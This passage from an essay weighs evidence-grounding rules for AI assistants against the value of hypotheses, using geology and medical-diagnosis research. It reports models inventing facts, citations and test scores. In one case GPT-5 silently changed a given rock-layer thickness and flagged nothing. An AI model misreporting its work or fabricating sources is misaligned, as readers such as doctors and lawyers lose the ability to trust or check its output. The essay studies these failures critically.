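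These tests score models against human preferences or publications, so a model loses marks for a good idea that nobody liked or pursued. TasteVal instead measures whether the ideas worked. The choice of standard may explain part of the difference, but feedback probably explains more, because an assistant that sees the result of each check is in a much better position than one that must rank five explanations in a single reply.

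### Guessed facts and invented sources

An explanation can also fail because it relies on a false claim. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The firm calls this a "hallucination rate", which here refers to wrong answers to factual questions, not to statements missing from a document. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings.

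A rate of 59% means that the model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are false. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, a 59% rate means that it gives wrong answers to about 236 of the other 400 and declines the remaining 164. A model with the same rate that got 900 right would give only 59 wrong answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra can answer many questions correctly, and only Claude Fable 5.2 got more right on the same test. But a user can't tell which answers are based on learned facts and which are guesses. If the cold-store manager asks how long this make of timer defrosts by default, a model may give a number even when it has no information about the timer, and that number would then look like evidence for the timer explanation.

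These figures show that when these two leading models don't know a fact, they guess more often than they admit they don't know, so a developer has good reason to worry about invented facts. The figures don't measure how often models propose bad hypotheses, because the questions ask for facts, and guessing a fact is different from offering a possible cause and calling it possible.

Invented sources are worse than wrong facts because they seem to offer the reader a way to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited and quoted judicial decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers used an early version of ChatGPT, and one case can't establish how often this happens. Niimi's more recent experiment with altered conference papers shows that the fault persists, at least when a model has no way to decline.

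No benchmark score for abduction makes up for invented evidence. A model that proposes the right cause 63% of the time is useful to someone who can check its suggestions, but if it also invents a document to support each one, the reader can no longer tell which are right. This risk justifies requiring every observation and source to be real, but not banning hypotheses, since an assistant can offer one without inventing evidence.

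### If the reasoning is only apparent

Some philosophers doubt that models perform abduction at all. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models have a "stochastic core" and an "abductive appearance". They reason that a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and because much of that text contains explanations, it learns what explanations look like. This includes the usual causes of common events and the habit of naming one as the most likely. But nothing in the process checks whether the model's hypotheses are true.

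Floridi and colleagues give an example in which someone asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then says that the battery is the most likely explanation "based on your description". The only detail the user gave is the cold, which fits both explanations. Floridi and colleagues see the closing judgement as a conversational move that the model has picked up from people. They also use the term "over-abduction" for a model's tendency to offer an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information.

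They consider the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They reply that a model's training may have included many similar problems, and that a small change to a problem can make the model fail where a person would adapt. The car-wash question contains such a change. Yet the four models that Hu and colleagues tested on those questions differed tenfold in how often the change misled them. If next-word prediction itself were the obstacle, their failure rates would probably be more similar.

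It has also become harder to argue that models do well only because the problems are familiar. Hall and Myers note that AI is now solving extremely complex, previously unsolved mathematical problems, so the solutions can't have been in the training data. But proofs are deductive, so they don't show that a model can weigh explanations of a temperature log.

Another objection is that newer models work through a problem in hidden text before answering. Floridi and colleagues reply that this hidden text is more next-word prediction, and that if a future system needed a special component for abduction, this would only confirm that language models lack it. This reply makes their thesis a claim about the process inside the model, which hardly any benchmark result could count against, whereas a grounding rule has to deal with the model's output.

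One could reply that users need good hypotheses, whatever produced them. Floridi and colleagues partly agree. They say that if an AI reaches the same hypothesis as a person by a different process, the difference may matter for justification but perhaps not for the content of the hypothesis. They also recommend using models to suggest explanations that people then assess. Peirce's account of testing also supports this reply, because a trial of the timer gives the same result whether the idea came from an engineer, a model or a lucky guess.

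The process behind an explanation does matter when the reader relies on the assistant's judgement instead of checking. If the model writes "most likely" only because such answers usually end that way, the reader should give the phrase no weight beyond the evidence cited for it. Floridi and colleagues suggest treating a model's output as "the opinion of an anonymous forum poster". On their view, a grounding rule should let an assistant propose hypotheses, require real evidence for them, and leave the verdict to a person. A ban on all conjecture would rule out the use of models that they recommend.

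Someone who cares only about the quality of the hypotheses could go further and argue that the rule should be looser where the assistant has a measured record than where it has none. People rely on many instruments they don't understand because the instruments have a good record. Similarly, if an assistant had ranked the causes of freezer faults correctly in several hundred past cases, its ranking would be some evidence in the next case, at least if that case was similar. Scores on short stories and murder mysteries don't measure how well an assistant diagnoses freezers.

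Floridi and colleagues' division of labour, in which the model proposes explanations and the person chooses among them, may also need adjusting. On DDXPlus, models were much better at ranking a list that contained the answer than at producing such a list. A manager might therefore do better to ask the assistant for possible causes, add any that the refrigeration engineer suggests, and then ask the assistant to compare the whole list against the documents. An entailment rule would block the first request and, in the comparison, would let the assistant say only which causes the documents rule out.

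## How do geologists reason when the evidence fits several histories?

The cold-store manager can check the timer by reading its setting. Geologists seldom have such an easy check. The rocks they ask about are usually buried, and the events that shaped them often ended millions of years ago, so geologists observe a small part of the ground and infer the rest.

### Two boreholes, two structures

In another invented case, a company drills two boreholes 1 km apart on level ground. It reaches the top of the same limestone layer at a depth of 500 m in the western borehole and 600 m in the eastern one. The layer may slope evenly between them, or it may be level but broken by a fault (a fracture along which the rock has moved), so that the eastern part sits 100 m lower.

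| Observation | Even slope | Level layer, one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in the western borehole | 500 m | 500 m |
| Depth in the eastern borehole | 600 m | 600 m |
| Depth in a new borehole halfway | 550 m | 500 m or 600 m |
| Tilt of the layer in a rock sample | about 6° | 0° |

The company has only the data in the first two rows, and both structures fit them exactly. The difference matters if the company wants to store gas in the limestone, since gas can leak along some faults. A new borehole that reached the limestone at 550 m would rule out the single fault, but not two faults of 50 m each.

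A seismic section can help fill the gap. Surveyors send sound waves into the ground, record the echoes from boundaries between rocks, and turn them into an image of a vertical slice. The image is blurred, and its vertical scale often gives the time an echo takes to return, not the depth. It also can't show movement towards or away from the viewer. A geologist still has to decide whether a break in a line of echoes is a fault, a steep fold or a patch of bad data.

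Even rocks at the surface can support two interpretations. *Sage Hen Flat pluton, California, and Increasing Trust by Communicating Uncertainty* (Shipley, Tikoff and Nelson, 2025) discusses a body of granite for which two published maps give contradictory underground shapes. Ernst and Hall's 1987 map shows a fault along the granite's western edge, while Bilodeau and Nelson's 1993 map shows the same edge as the place where molten granite pushed into older rock.

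### Keeping several explanations in play

In his 1890 essay *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned against settling on one explanation too early. He observed that people who invent an explanation soon feel a parent's affection for it, and then notice mainly the facts that suit it. He proposed thinking of every reasonable explanation at the start and working out how to test each one, so that the investigator is less likely to have a favourite.

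The method also allows several explanations to be true together. Chamberlin's example was the basins of the Great Lakes, where rivers had cut valleys, glaciers had deepened them, and the weight of the ice had bent the crust. The useful question was how much each had contributed. The refrigeration engineer's calculation couldn't have answered it, because it assumed exactly one listed cause. Chamberlin admitted that nobody can put several lines of thought into words at once, which makes the method hard to write up. The method also doesn't guarantee that the true explanation is on the list, so the bad-lot objection still applies.

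Experimental scientists have sometimes looked down on this kind of work. *Explicit Instruction of Scientific Uncertainty*, a paper on science teaching, cites the philosopher Robert Frodeman on their complaints about missing data, the lack of laboratory control and the vast scales of time and space. Frodeman himself described geology as an interpretive and historical science in a 1995 paper. He compared a geologist to the reader of a difficult text, who understands each part through a guess about the whole and revises the guess when a part doesn't fit.

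The philosopher Carol Cleland has argued that historical sciences test their ideas differently from experimental ones but aren't inferior to them. Experimenters repeat an event under controlled conditions, while geologists look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of the rival histories explains much better than the others. Cleland thinks this often works because events leave many traces, and a few of them can be enough to identify the cause. It can fail when erosion or later movement has destroyed the traces that would distinguish the histories.

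After Silverpit, a structure 3 km wide buried under the North Sea, was discovered in 2002, some geologists attributed it to an asteroid, and others to moving salt or a volcanic collapse. According to Space Daily's *Asteroid strike confirmed as cause of Silverpit Crater in North Sea*, most geologists in a 2009 magazine poll rejected the asteroid explanation. In *The silver bullet*, Nicholson, de Jonge-Anderson and Parr (2025) then presented new evidence for an impact, including crystals, recovered from an oil well, that had been under pressures hardly anything but an impact produces. Kornei (2025) quotes a scientist who finds this evidence convincing but points out that the team has only one grain of quartz and one of feldspar, and that these could have washed in from another crater.

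If the asteroid explanation is right, the majority in 2009 was wrong. But a rule that kept the asteroid out of the discussion until a document supported it would have made things worse, because geologists have little reason to search drilling waste for shocked crystals unless they are already considering an impact.

### One image, 412 answers

Geologists rarely learn the true structure of the rocks they interpret, so it is hard to say how often they are right. Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007), in *What do you think this is?*, avoided this problem by using a computer to model rocks whose structure they knew. They stretched a stack of flat layers until a fault formed and one side slid down, then squeezed the layers so that the same fault moved in the opposite direction, a sequence called inversion. They then calculated a synthetic seismic section from the result.

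In 2005 and 2006 they gave a printed copy to 412 geoscientists at conferences, workshops and universities, and asked each for a single interpretation. They sorted the answers by the main process shown.

| Interpretation | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Thrusting (squeezing only) | 26% |
| Inversion (the true history) | 21% |
| Rising salt or mud | 8% |
| Extension (stretching only) | 6% |
| Sideways movement | 2% |
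| Other | 5% |
| Unclear | 32% |

Only 10% showed inversion on a single fault, as in the model. Bond and colleagues also accepted the other 11%, which showed stretching and squeezing somewhere in the section.

Their statement that 79% applied the wrong concept is a little harsh, because it counts every unclear answer as wrong. Among the answers they could classify, about 31% were right. They had also designed the image to fit several realistic structures, so a thrust interpretation could be sensible and still false. The participants couldn't collect more data or check whether the structure could have formed as drawn, as geologists normally would next. Many asked where the section came from and got no answer.

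Participants with more than 15 years' experience answered incorrectly as often as students did, 76% in both groups. Specialists in inversion identified it only slightly more often than everyone else, 25% against 20%. Two professionals, each with over 15 years' experience, marked the same features near the top of the image as faults. The thrust specialist called them thrust faults and the extension specialist called them extensional faults, but the model had no faults there.

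About 62% of participants marked a feature, often gas or rising mud, in a patch with almost no echoes. The model had only a small fault there. An oil company could take gas there as a sign of something worth drilling for.

Training seems to have mattered more than years of work. Alcalde (2017), in *The importance of structural model availability*, reports that a 2012 study of 184 participants found a correlation between accuracy and education. The number of techniques a person used, such as tracing layers, marking faults or adding notes, made a larger difference. Of the people who used one technique, 13% were right, compared with 25% of those who used two and 52% of those who used three. Bond and colleagues take the number of techniques as a sign of how closely someone had examined the data.

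### Writing down how the rocks got there

In *Structural model creation*, Bond, Johnson and Ellis (2015) re-examined these answers, and one technique stood out. Of the 28 people who showed some thought about how the structure had developed through time, 24 were right, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. Thinking about the history may help, or people who had already worked out the answer may have found its history easy to sketch.

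They also showed 19 geologists the same structure in data from 11 boreholes instead of a seismic image, and 13 recognised inversion. The sparser evidence may have forced them to think about what lay between the boreholes. But the borehole sheets also identified the faults and rock units, and most participants were mining geologists, who may have known such structures better.

Macrae, Bond and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation*, ran an experiment on how thinking about geological history affects people's interpretations of a real seismic section from the North Sea. Five leading experts had interpreted the section separately and produced five different structures, all of which fitted the data and obeyed the rules of geology. The researchers scored each participant's interpretation by how many key features it shared with the closest expert interpretation.

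Managers at four oil and gas companies randomly divided 49 geoscientists into two groups. One group was asked only to interpret the image, while the other was also asked to focus on how the geology had evolved and summarise this in writing. The second group averaged 4.12, 62% higher than the first group's 2.54, although it had less experience and took less time. Most of the first group said afterwards that they had considered the evolution, but only one had left any evidence of doing so.

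The score measures agreement with experts because nobody knows the true structure. Still, the result is good evidence that people interpret a structure better when they have to explain how it formed. A strict grounding rule would forbid an assistant from writing that history. The assistant might still work it out before answering, but the reader couldn't check it.

### How well do experts know their own uncertainty?

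The 2007 experiment showed that experienced people are often wrong, but it didn't show how sure they were. In *Uncertainty in geological interpretations*, Randle, Bond and colleagues (2019) measured how sure experts were about a simpler question, the depth of a buried boundary. They used expert elicitation, a structured way of turning experts' opinions into probabilities.

Groups of four to six geologists from the British Geological Survey studied cross-sections of the ground below three cities, with 30 places marked on them. For each place, every expert gave a middle estimate of the boundary's position and a range that should contain it half the time. Each group then discussed the numbers and agreed on a single set. Randle and colleagues compared these ranges with errors from earlier experiments, in which researchers had hidden some boreholes from interpreters and measured how far off their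 drawings were.

| City | Range too wide | About right | Range too narrow | All places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Glasgow | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| London | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 11 | 13 | 30 |

The experts were too confident in 13 places and not confident enough in six. The direction of the error changed from city to city, so widening every range would not have corrected it. In Glasgow, the group's range was too narrow at one place and too wide at another in effectively the same cross-section.

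In some places, a single middle estimate was also misleading. Near a steep-sided buried valley, the experts expected a borehole to hit either the valley floor or the higher rock beside it, and rarely the slope between, so the average of the two depths was one that none of them believed. Someone with two explanations in mind should report both, with a probability for each.

Randle and colleagues suggest that geologists are poorly calibrated because they rarely find out whether their interpretations were right. They propose hiding some of the data during a first interpretation, then using it to show geologists their errors. The study included only three groups from one organisation, so it can't establish how common overconfidence is among geologists generally.

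### Solid, dashed and dotted

If experts can't avoid interpretation and often get it wrong, their readers need to know which parts of their work are interpretation. Geological maps show this by convention, using lines whose meanings W. H. Bradley of the US Geological Survey (USGS) set out in 1956. Geologists also add question marks where they doubt that a feature exists or that they have identified it correctly.

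| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Solid | accurately located |
| Long dashes | approximately located |
| Short dashes | indefinite or inferred |
| Dots | concealed, for example under gravel |
| Question marks added | existence or identity in doubt |

Bradley added that many dashed lines don't make a map worse, as long as readers can tell how accurate each location is. In the current national standard, the Federal Geographic Data Committee (FGDC) similarly warns against using the standard's symbols so rigidly that people can't communicate their interpretations.

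Suppose a boundary between sandstone and shale runs for 4 km across a grassy valley, and a geologist can see it only in three stream banks, for 20 m in each. A rule against drawing anything unobserved would leave 60 m of the boundary on the map, or 1.5% of its length. It would also remove most of the map's colour, because the colour between outcrops represents rock that nobody has seen. The cross-section below the map would be blank except where somebody had drilled.

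An entailment rule would allow slightly more. If there is sandstone on one hillside and shale on the other, at least one boundary must lie between them. The assistant could say so, but it couldn't say where the boundary is, which a builder needs to know to work out which rock is under a planned house.

The convention also has a weakness, because a dashed line can mean either that the geologist is sure the boundary exists but not exactly where, or that the geologist doubts it exists. The New Mexico Bureau of Geology and Mineral Resources (NMBGMR) therefore records separately whether a feature is exposed and how confident the geologist is about its nature. But when its staff convert older maps that have only solid and dashed lines, they assume the confidence is "certain". If the original geologist dashed a line because the boundary might not exist, the conversion removes that doubt, much as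 a checking program can drop the word "probably" when it splits an answer into claims.

### What language models have done so far

Recent language-model projects in geology have mostly tested easier tasks than inferring a buried structure from ambiguous evidence. *GeoSIRR 1.0* (Anikiev, Mosquera and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-5 turns a written description of the rocks into a cross-section. The model writes coordinates for each body of rock, and a program checks the shapes for gaps and overlaps. The researchers tested the system on descriptions of a curved fault, an intrusion of molten rock and a growing delta, and repeated the first two tests with broadly similar results.

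The description already contains the structure, so this mainly tests how well the system can draw it. Anikiev and colleagues didn't test the system on a real section or one with a hidden answer, and it doesn't estimate uncertainty. When a description is incomplete, the system can suggest default values for the missing details.

The intrusion example shows why such choices should be visible. The description specified layers totaling 9 km in thickness for a section only 8 km deep. The bottom layer should have been 2.5 km thick, but GPT-5 made it 0.5 km in one run and 1.5 km in another. None of the comments it wrote beside the coordinates mentions the conflict. A reader who saw only the finished drawing would have no reason to suspect that the model had changed a measurement it was given.

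Anikiev and colleagues also asked the model how sea level had changed while the delta grew. The model's answer was that sea level had been stable or falling, and they judged this correct and sufficient. But a delta can also advance while the sea rises, if rivers bring enough sediment. The answer omitted this possibility, which Chamberlin would have wanted included. Since the delta was imaginary, there was no true history to check the answer against.

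A project on underwater landslides comes closer to how geologists weigh evidence. In *Geoscience-Aware AI for Interpretable Seismic Interpretation of Mass Transport Deposits*, Talbi, Armitage and colleagues (2026) use language models to read scientific papers and link features in seismic images to the processes that could have caused them. Each link is rated from weak to strong, so a feature can support a process without proving it. In preliminary results, the system recovered about 68% of the concepts that experts had defined, which tests whether it can reproduce experts' ideas from the literature. Talbi and colleagues don't report whether it interprets actual seismic images correctly, or whether "strong" links identify the right process more often than "weak" ones.

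*From Unstructured Geological Data to 3D Models* (Welkenhuysen, Rodriguez and Piessens, 2026) describes a different division of work at the Geological Survey of Belgium. A language model extracts depths and rock types from old drilling records and classifies them under fixed rules meant to limit hallucinations. Geologists then test alternative arrangements of the layers and add outside knowledge, such as the position of a fault. The strict rules therefore apply to reading the records, while conjecture is left to the geologists. The project is still under way and has no published results on accuracy.

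In *From Earth to algorithms*, Cleverley recommends using language models to explore hypotheses. He also advises geologists to check whether an authoritative source supports the model's claims. This check is sensible for a depth or a rock type, but no source can confirm a new hypothesis about rocks that nobody has drilled.

None of these projects tested a model the way Bond and colleagues tested 412 geoscientists, with an ambiguous section that had a known answer. Bond and colleagues published the image and the answer in 2007, so a fair test of a language model would need a new image.

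## How do doctors move from findings to a diagnosis?

Doctors collect findings, such as symptoms and test results, and infer the disease that produced them. Geologists face much the same problem, but a doctor's patient can answer questions and may get worse before the doctor reaches a diagnosis. A differential diagnosis is a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, usually with the most likely first.

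### A fever in June

In an invented case, a 46-year-old man comes to an emergency department in Missouri in June. He has had a fever, a headache and aching muscles for four days, but no rash. Blood tests show low white cells, low platelets (the cell fragments that help blood clot) and slightly raised liver enzymes. He cleared brush on his land two weeks ago and doesn't remember a tick bite. Nobody has recorded what medicines he takes.

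The doctor sums this up as "acute fever with low white cells and platelets after tick exposure". Her summary already contains a conjecture, because the record mentions brush but no tick. She then writes a ranked differential:

1. Ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. It would explain the fever, the blood results and the timing.
2. A viral infection. Many viruses cause fever and aches, and some lower both blood counts.
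3. Rocky Mountain spotted fever, another infection spread by ticks. Most patients eventually develop a rash, and he has none so far.
4. A reaction to a medicine. She can't rank this properly until somebody asks what he takes.

The doctor ranks the diseases by probability, but she doesn't treat them in that order. Rocky Mountain spotted fever can kill quickly, and the antibiotic doxycycline treats both it and ehrlichiosis, so she sends blood for testing and starts the drug without waiting days for the results. Peirce advised testing hypotheses early if they take little money or effort to test. A doctor also has to consider the harm of delay if the patient has a dangerous disease.

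| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| His white cells and platelets are low. | The record |
| He cleared brush two weeks ago. | The record, which reports what he said |
| Ehrlichiosis often lowers both counts and raises liver enzymes. | The literature |
| Doctors should start doxycycline as soon as they suspect ehrlichiosis. | The literature |
| A tick probably bit him while he was clearing brush. | An inference about him |
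| Ehrlichiosis is the likeliest explanation of his findings. | An inference about him |
| He should start doxycycline today. | The literature, applied to an inference about him |

An assistant under an entailment rule could give the doctor only the first four statements and could not connect the man to the disease. It would have to leave out the advice to start doxycycline today, just as it would the advice to check the freezer's timer.

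More literature wouldn't remove the need for inference. Suppose a study had followed 200 Missouri patients with the same findings, and 120 had ehrlichiosis. The assistant could cite the 60%, but somebody would still have to judge whether this man resembles those patients.

### Stopping too soon

Premature closure is the error of settling on a diagnosis before checking it properly and no longer considering alternatives. Suppose a nurse wrote "viral illness" in the man's record before the blood results arrived. A doctor who has seen a dozen viral fevers that week may agree, attribute the low platelets to the virus and send him home. Davey's angry roommate made the same mistake about the kitchen. Writing a differential helps to prevent this error, as does asking which findings the favoured diagnosis doesn't explain.

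A strict grounding rule could make premature closure worse by favouring whichever diagnosis somebody wrote down first. The assistant may repeat "viral illness", at least as the nurse's opinion, because it is in the record, but it must leave out ehrlichiosis because no document about the man mentions it.

Even a careful differential diagnosis can omit the true disease. In 2009, doctors in Missouri suspected ehrlichiosis in two farmers with similar findings, but the tests for it were negative. The cause was a previously undescribed virus, now called Heartland virus.

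### AI on real patients and published puzzles

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 79 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and about 84% of the time they said they couldn't tell. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

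| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8 | 54.4 | 48.1 |
| First evaluation by a doctor | 69.6 | 60.8 | 50.6 |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7 | 75.9 | 68.4 |

The model's advantage was largest at triage, when the least information was available, but even there it was ahead of the better physician by only nine patients. *Science* published the final version of the study in 2026, with slightly different figures. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports 76 cases and triage scores of 67.1% for the model and 50.0–55.3% for the physicians.

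An entailment rule would have deleted all 79 of the model's triage lists, including the 52 that contained the right diagnosis. The practical loss would be smaller, because each physician had thought of the right diagnosis for about half the patients. The computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model was giving blinded second opinions, not making decisions in real time. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often have to decide where to send a patient and what to do immediately, whether or not they can name the disease.

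They also gave o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. It chose the correct next test in 87.5% of cases and an unhelpful one in 1.5%. Some of these published cases may have been in its training data, but its diagnostic accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

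Another of their experiments used R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for how well someone documents the reasoning behind a diagnosis. On 20 simulated patients, each at four stages, o1-preview earned full marks for 78 of 80 write-ups. Senior physicians did so for 28 of 80, and doctors in training for 16. A model can evidently write down grounds that a physician finds clear and complete, which is most of what a step-shown rule requires. The scale doesn't measure whether the model reached its diagnosis by the steps it wrote down.

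The results look much worse in a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, every model failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis. A model failed a question unless its answer was fully correct. A list naming four of the five diseases in an answer key would fail, but Brodeur and colleagues would give it full marks if it included the patient's disease.

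Their scale, however, doesn't penalise overly long lists. One of the researchers on the *JAMA Network Open* study told Medical Economics that the models did far better at final diagnoses than at differentials. The researcher argued that this gap matters because doctors use the differential to choose tests, and an unnecessary possibility could delay a stroke patient's care by an hour.

A good list also helps only if the doctor uses it well. For six older cases, Brodeur and colleagues report median scores of 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians who could consult GPT-4, and 74% for physicians with only ordinary references. These figures are rough because there were so few cases, but they suggest that access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' answers.

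### What retrieval does to medical answers

Developers often connect medical assistants to a library of articles and guidelines, hoping to make answers more accurate and easier to check. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, using 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question twice, once with 16 retrieved passages and once without. Eighteen medical students and doctors checked the passages and all 800 answers.

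Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained anything a good answer needed, and for 31% of the questions none did. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. Llama's share fell only from 39.5% to 38.5%, but Llama left out more essential facts. When the search missed such a fact, Llama's score for including it fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models dropped information they had given when answering without documents.

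This part of the study measured whether answers contained correct and essential facts, so it doesn't show how retrieval affects diagnosis. To test that, Kim and colleagues used 1,278 published cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenges. They also tried an improved form of retrieval. The model first answers without documents, and its reasoning is then used as the search query. A filter removes irrelevant passages before the model writes its final answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no retrieval.

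| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval made no clear difference to the three older models, but it made GPT-5.4 worse. Kim and colleagues think strong models' training already covers most of what such a library contains, so the passages add little and can still cause errors.

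The closest test to the fever case used 2,019 records of real dermatology consultations. The models wrote ranked lists of possible diagnoses from the clinical notes, with no answer options. Ordinary retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's first diagnosis by 8.2 percentage points, and improved retrieval raised it by 10.5. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, ordinary retrieval made little difference and improved retrieval added 5.3 points. Dermatologists reviewed 40 of the cases and found that the lists missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether or not the model had used retrieval.

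In all these tests the models could also use what they already knew, so the figures measure the effect of adding documents, not of restricting the models to them. The figures are evidence against the assumption that more sources always improve diagnosis. They also suggest that a preliminary guess can help find evidence, since the improved method starts with one.

The guess can also mislead the search. In one child's case, the model's first guess was parvovirus B19 infection, so the search concentrated on that and found no evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. This resembles premature closure, and searching separately for each disease on a differential might have prevented it.

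### A citation can be real and still not support the claim

Kim and colleagues also checked the models' references. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited was real and had used that dose, but hadn't examined its safety.

Some references, 11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's, came from outside the retrieved passages. Kim and colleagues looked for a sample of these and couldn't confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

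SourceCheckup is a method for testing whether the sources a model cites support its medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, reports that in SourceCheckup tests some answers with valid links were not fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. The paper separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and plans.

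A good article could pass all three tests as a source for "ehrlichiosis often lowers platelets", but no article could pass the second test for "this man probably has ehrlichiosis", because none is about him. A checker that requires a supporting source for every sentence would reject the diagnosis along with the claim about ibuprofen. If it accepted the article about platelets as support for the diagnosis, it would hide the inference that the doctor most needs to examine.

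### When a guess enters the chart

Unlike a differential, a record summary tells the next doctor what is already known, and that doctor may not have time to check it against the original notes. Suppose the chart lists "suspected ehrlichiosis, test pending", and the assistant shortens this to "ehrlichiosis" in its summary. If the test comes back negative and nobody corrects the summary, the man's medical history will contain a false entry, and a doctor who sees him with another fever next summer may rely on it.

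The same can happen with invented test results. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, describes one in which Zhang and colleagues (not the team that tested abstention) counted made-up scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. GPT-4 produced three and LLaMA-2 produced 27. According to the review, a wrong score stated confidently could change how doctors stage the disease. Only two of the 11 studies measured hallucinations or errors.

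It is unclear how common such errors are in summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risk to patients. Without that analysis, the rates are of limited use, because some errors, such as a wrong drug dose, are much more dangerous than others.

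In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers compared notes written by a language model with notes written by physicians. They gave the model's notes the top mark for correctness in 98 of 150 ratings, and the physicians' notes in 136 of 150. On a five-point scale for patient safety, the model's notes averaged 4.06 and the physicians' notes 4.50. These ratings are opinions about quality, not counts of invented facts, but they give little reason to relax evidence-grounding rules for handoff notes.

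A strict grounding rule does much less harm here than in diagnosis. It forbids the invented score and the change from "suspected ehrlichiosis" to "ehrlichiosis". The assistant can still report the doctor's suspicion, because the chart records it. It can't add its own suspicion, but that would be safer in a separate differential.

### What happens to the word "probable"

Doctors often have to act before they are certain, and they have several terms for an uncertain diagnosis. A working diagnosis is one a doctor acts on for now and is prepared to change, much like the working hypothesis Dellsén recommends. "Probable" and "suspected" also mark a diagnosis as uncertain, usually without a numerical probability. "Rule out ehrlichiosis" can confuse outsiders, because it means the doctor still considers ehrlichiosis possible.

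US health agencies use a stricter definition of "probable" when they count cases of ehrlichiosis. They require laboratory evidence that supports the diagnosis without confirming it. The doctor in Missouri could reasonably write "probable ehrlichiosis" before any such evidence arrived, so an assistant that combined her notes with the official figures would mix two definitions.

Hospitals also convert diagnoses into standard codes for billing and statistics. Under the official US coding guidelines, what happens to an uncertain diagnosis depends on where the patient received care. If the man goes home from the emergency department with "probable ehrlichiosis", the coder must not code ehrlichiosis and instead records what is certain, such as the fever. If the hospital admits him and his discharge note still says "probable ehrlichiosis", the coder records ehrlichiosis as though it were established.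 (There are exceptions, including HIV, which coders record only when it is confirmed.)

The same two words can therefore be coded as "fever" or "ehrlichiosis" depending on whether the hospital admitted him. An assistant that later saw only the hospital's codes could report that he had ehrlichiosis and still satisfy the strictest grounding rule, because the diagnosis now appears in a source.

### What US guidance asks software to show

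The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a category that can include software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs for health professionals fall outside it. To be excluded, a program must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
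3. It supports a health professional's decisions and doesn't direct them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical tests. The output should also give the relevant facts about the patient and any "knowns/unknowns", such as missing data. In the fever case, the software would show the blood results, the history of clearing brush and the fact that nobody had recorded his medicines. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

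The FDA's guidance doesn't require a source to state the patient's diagnosis. One of its examples is software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, provided that a professional reviews and finalises the output. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements against such software if it otherwise meets the criteria. The guidance is thus closer to a step-shown rule than to an entailment rule, but it goes further, because a doctor also needs to know how well the software has performed and what information it lacked. Kim and colleagues note that citations alone don't make an answer verifiable, so a list of references wouldn't be enough.

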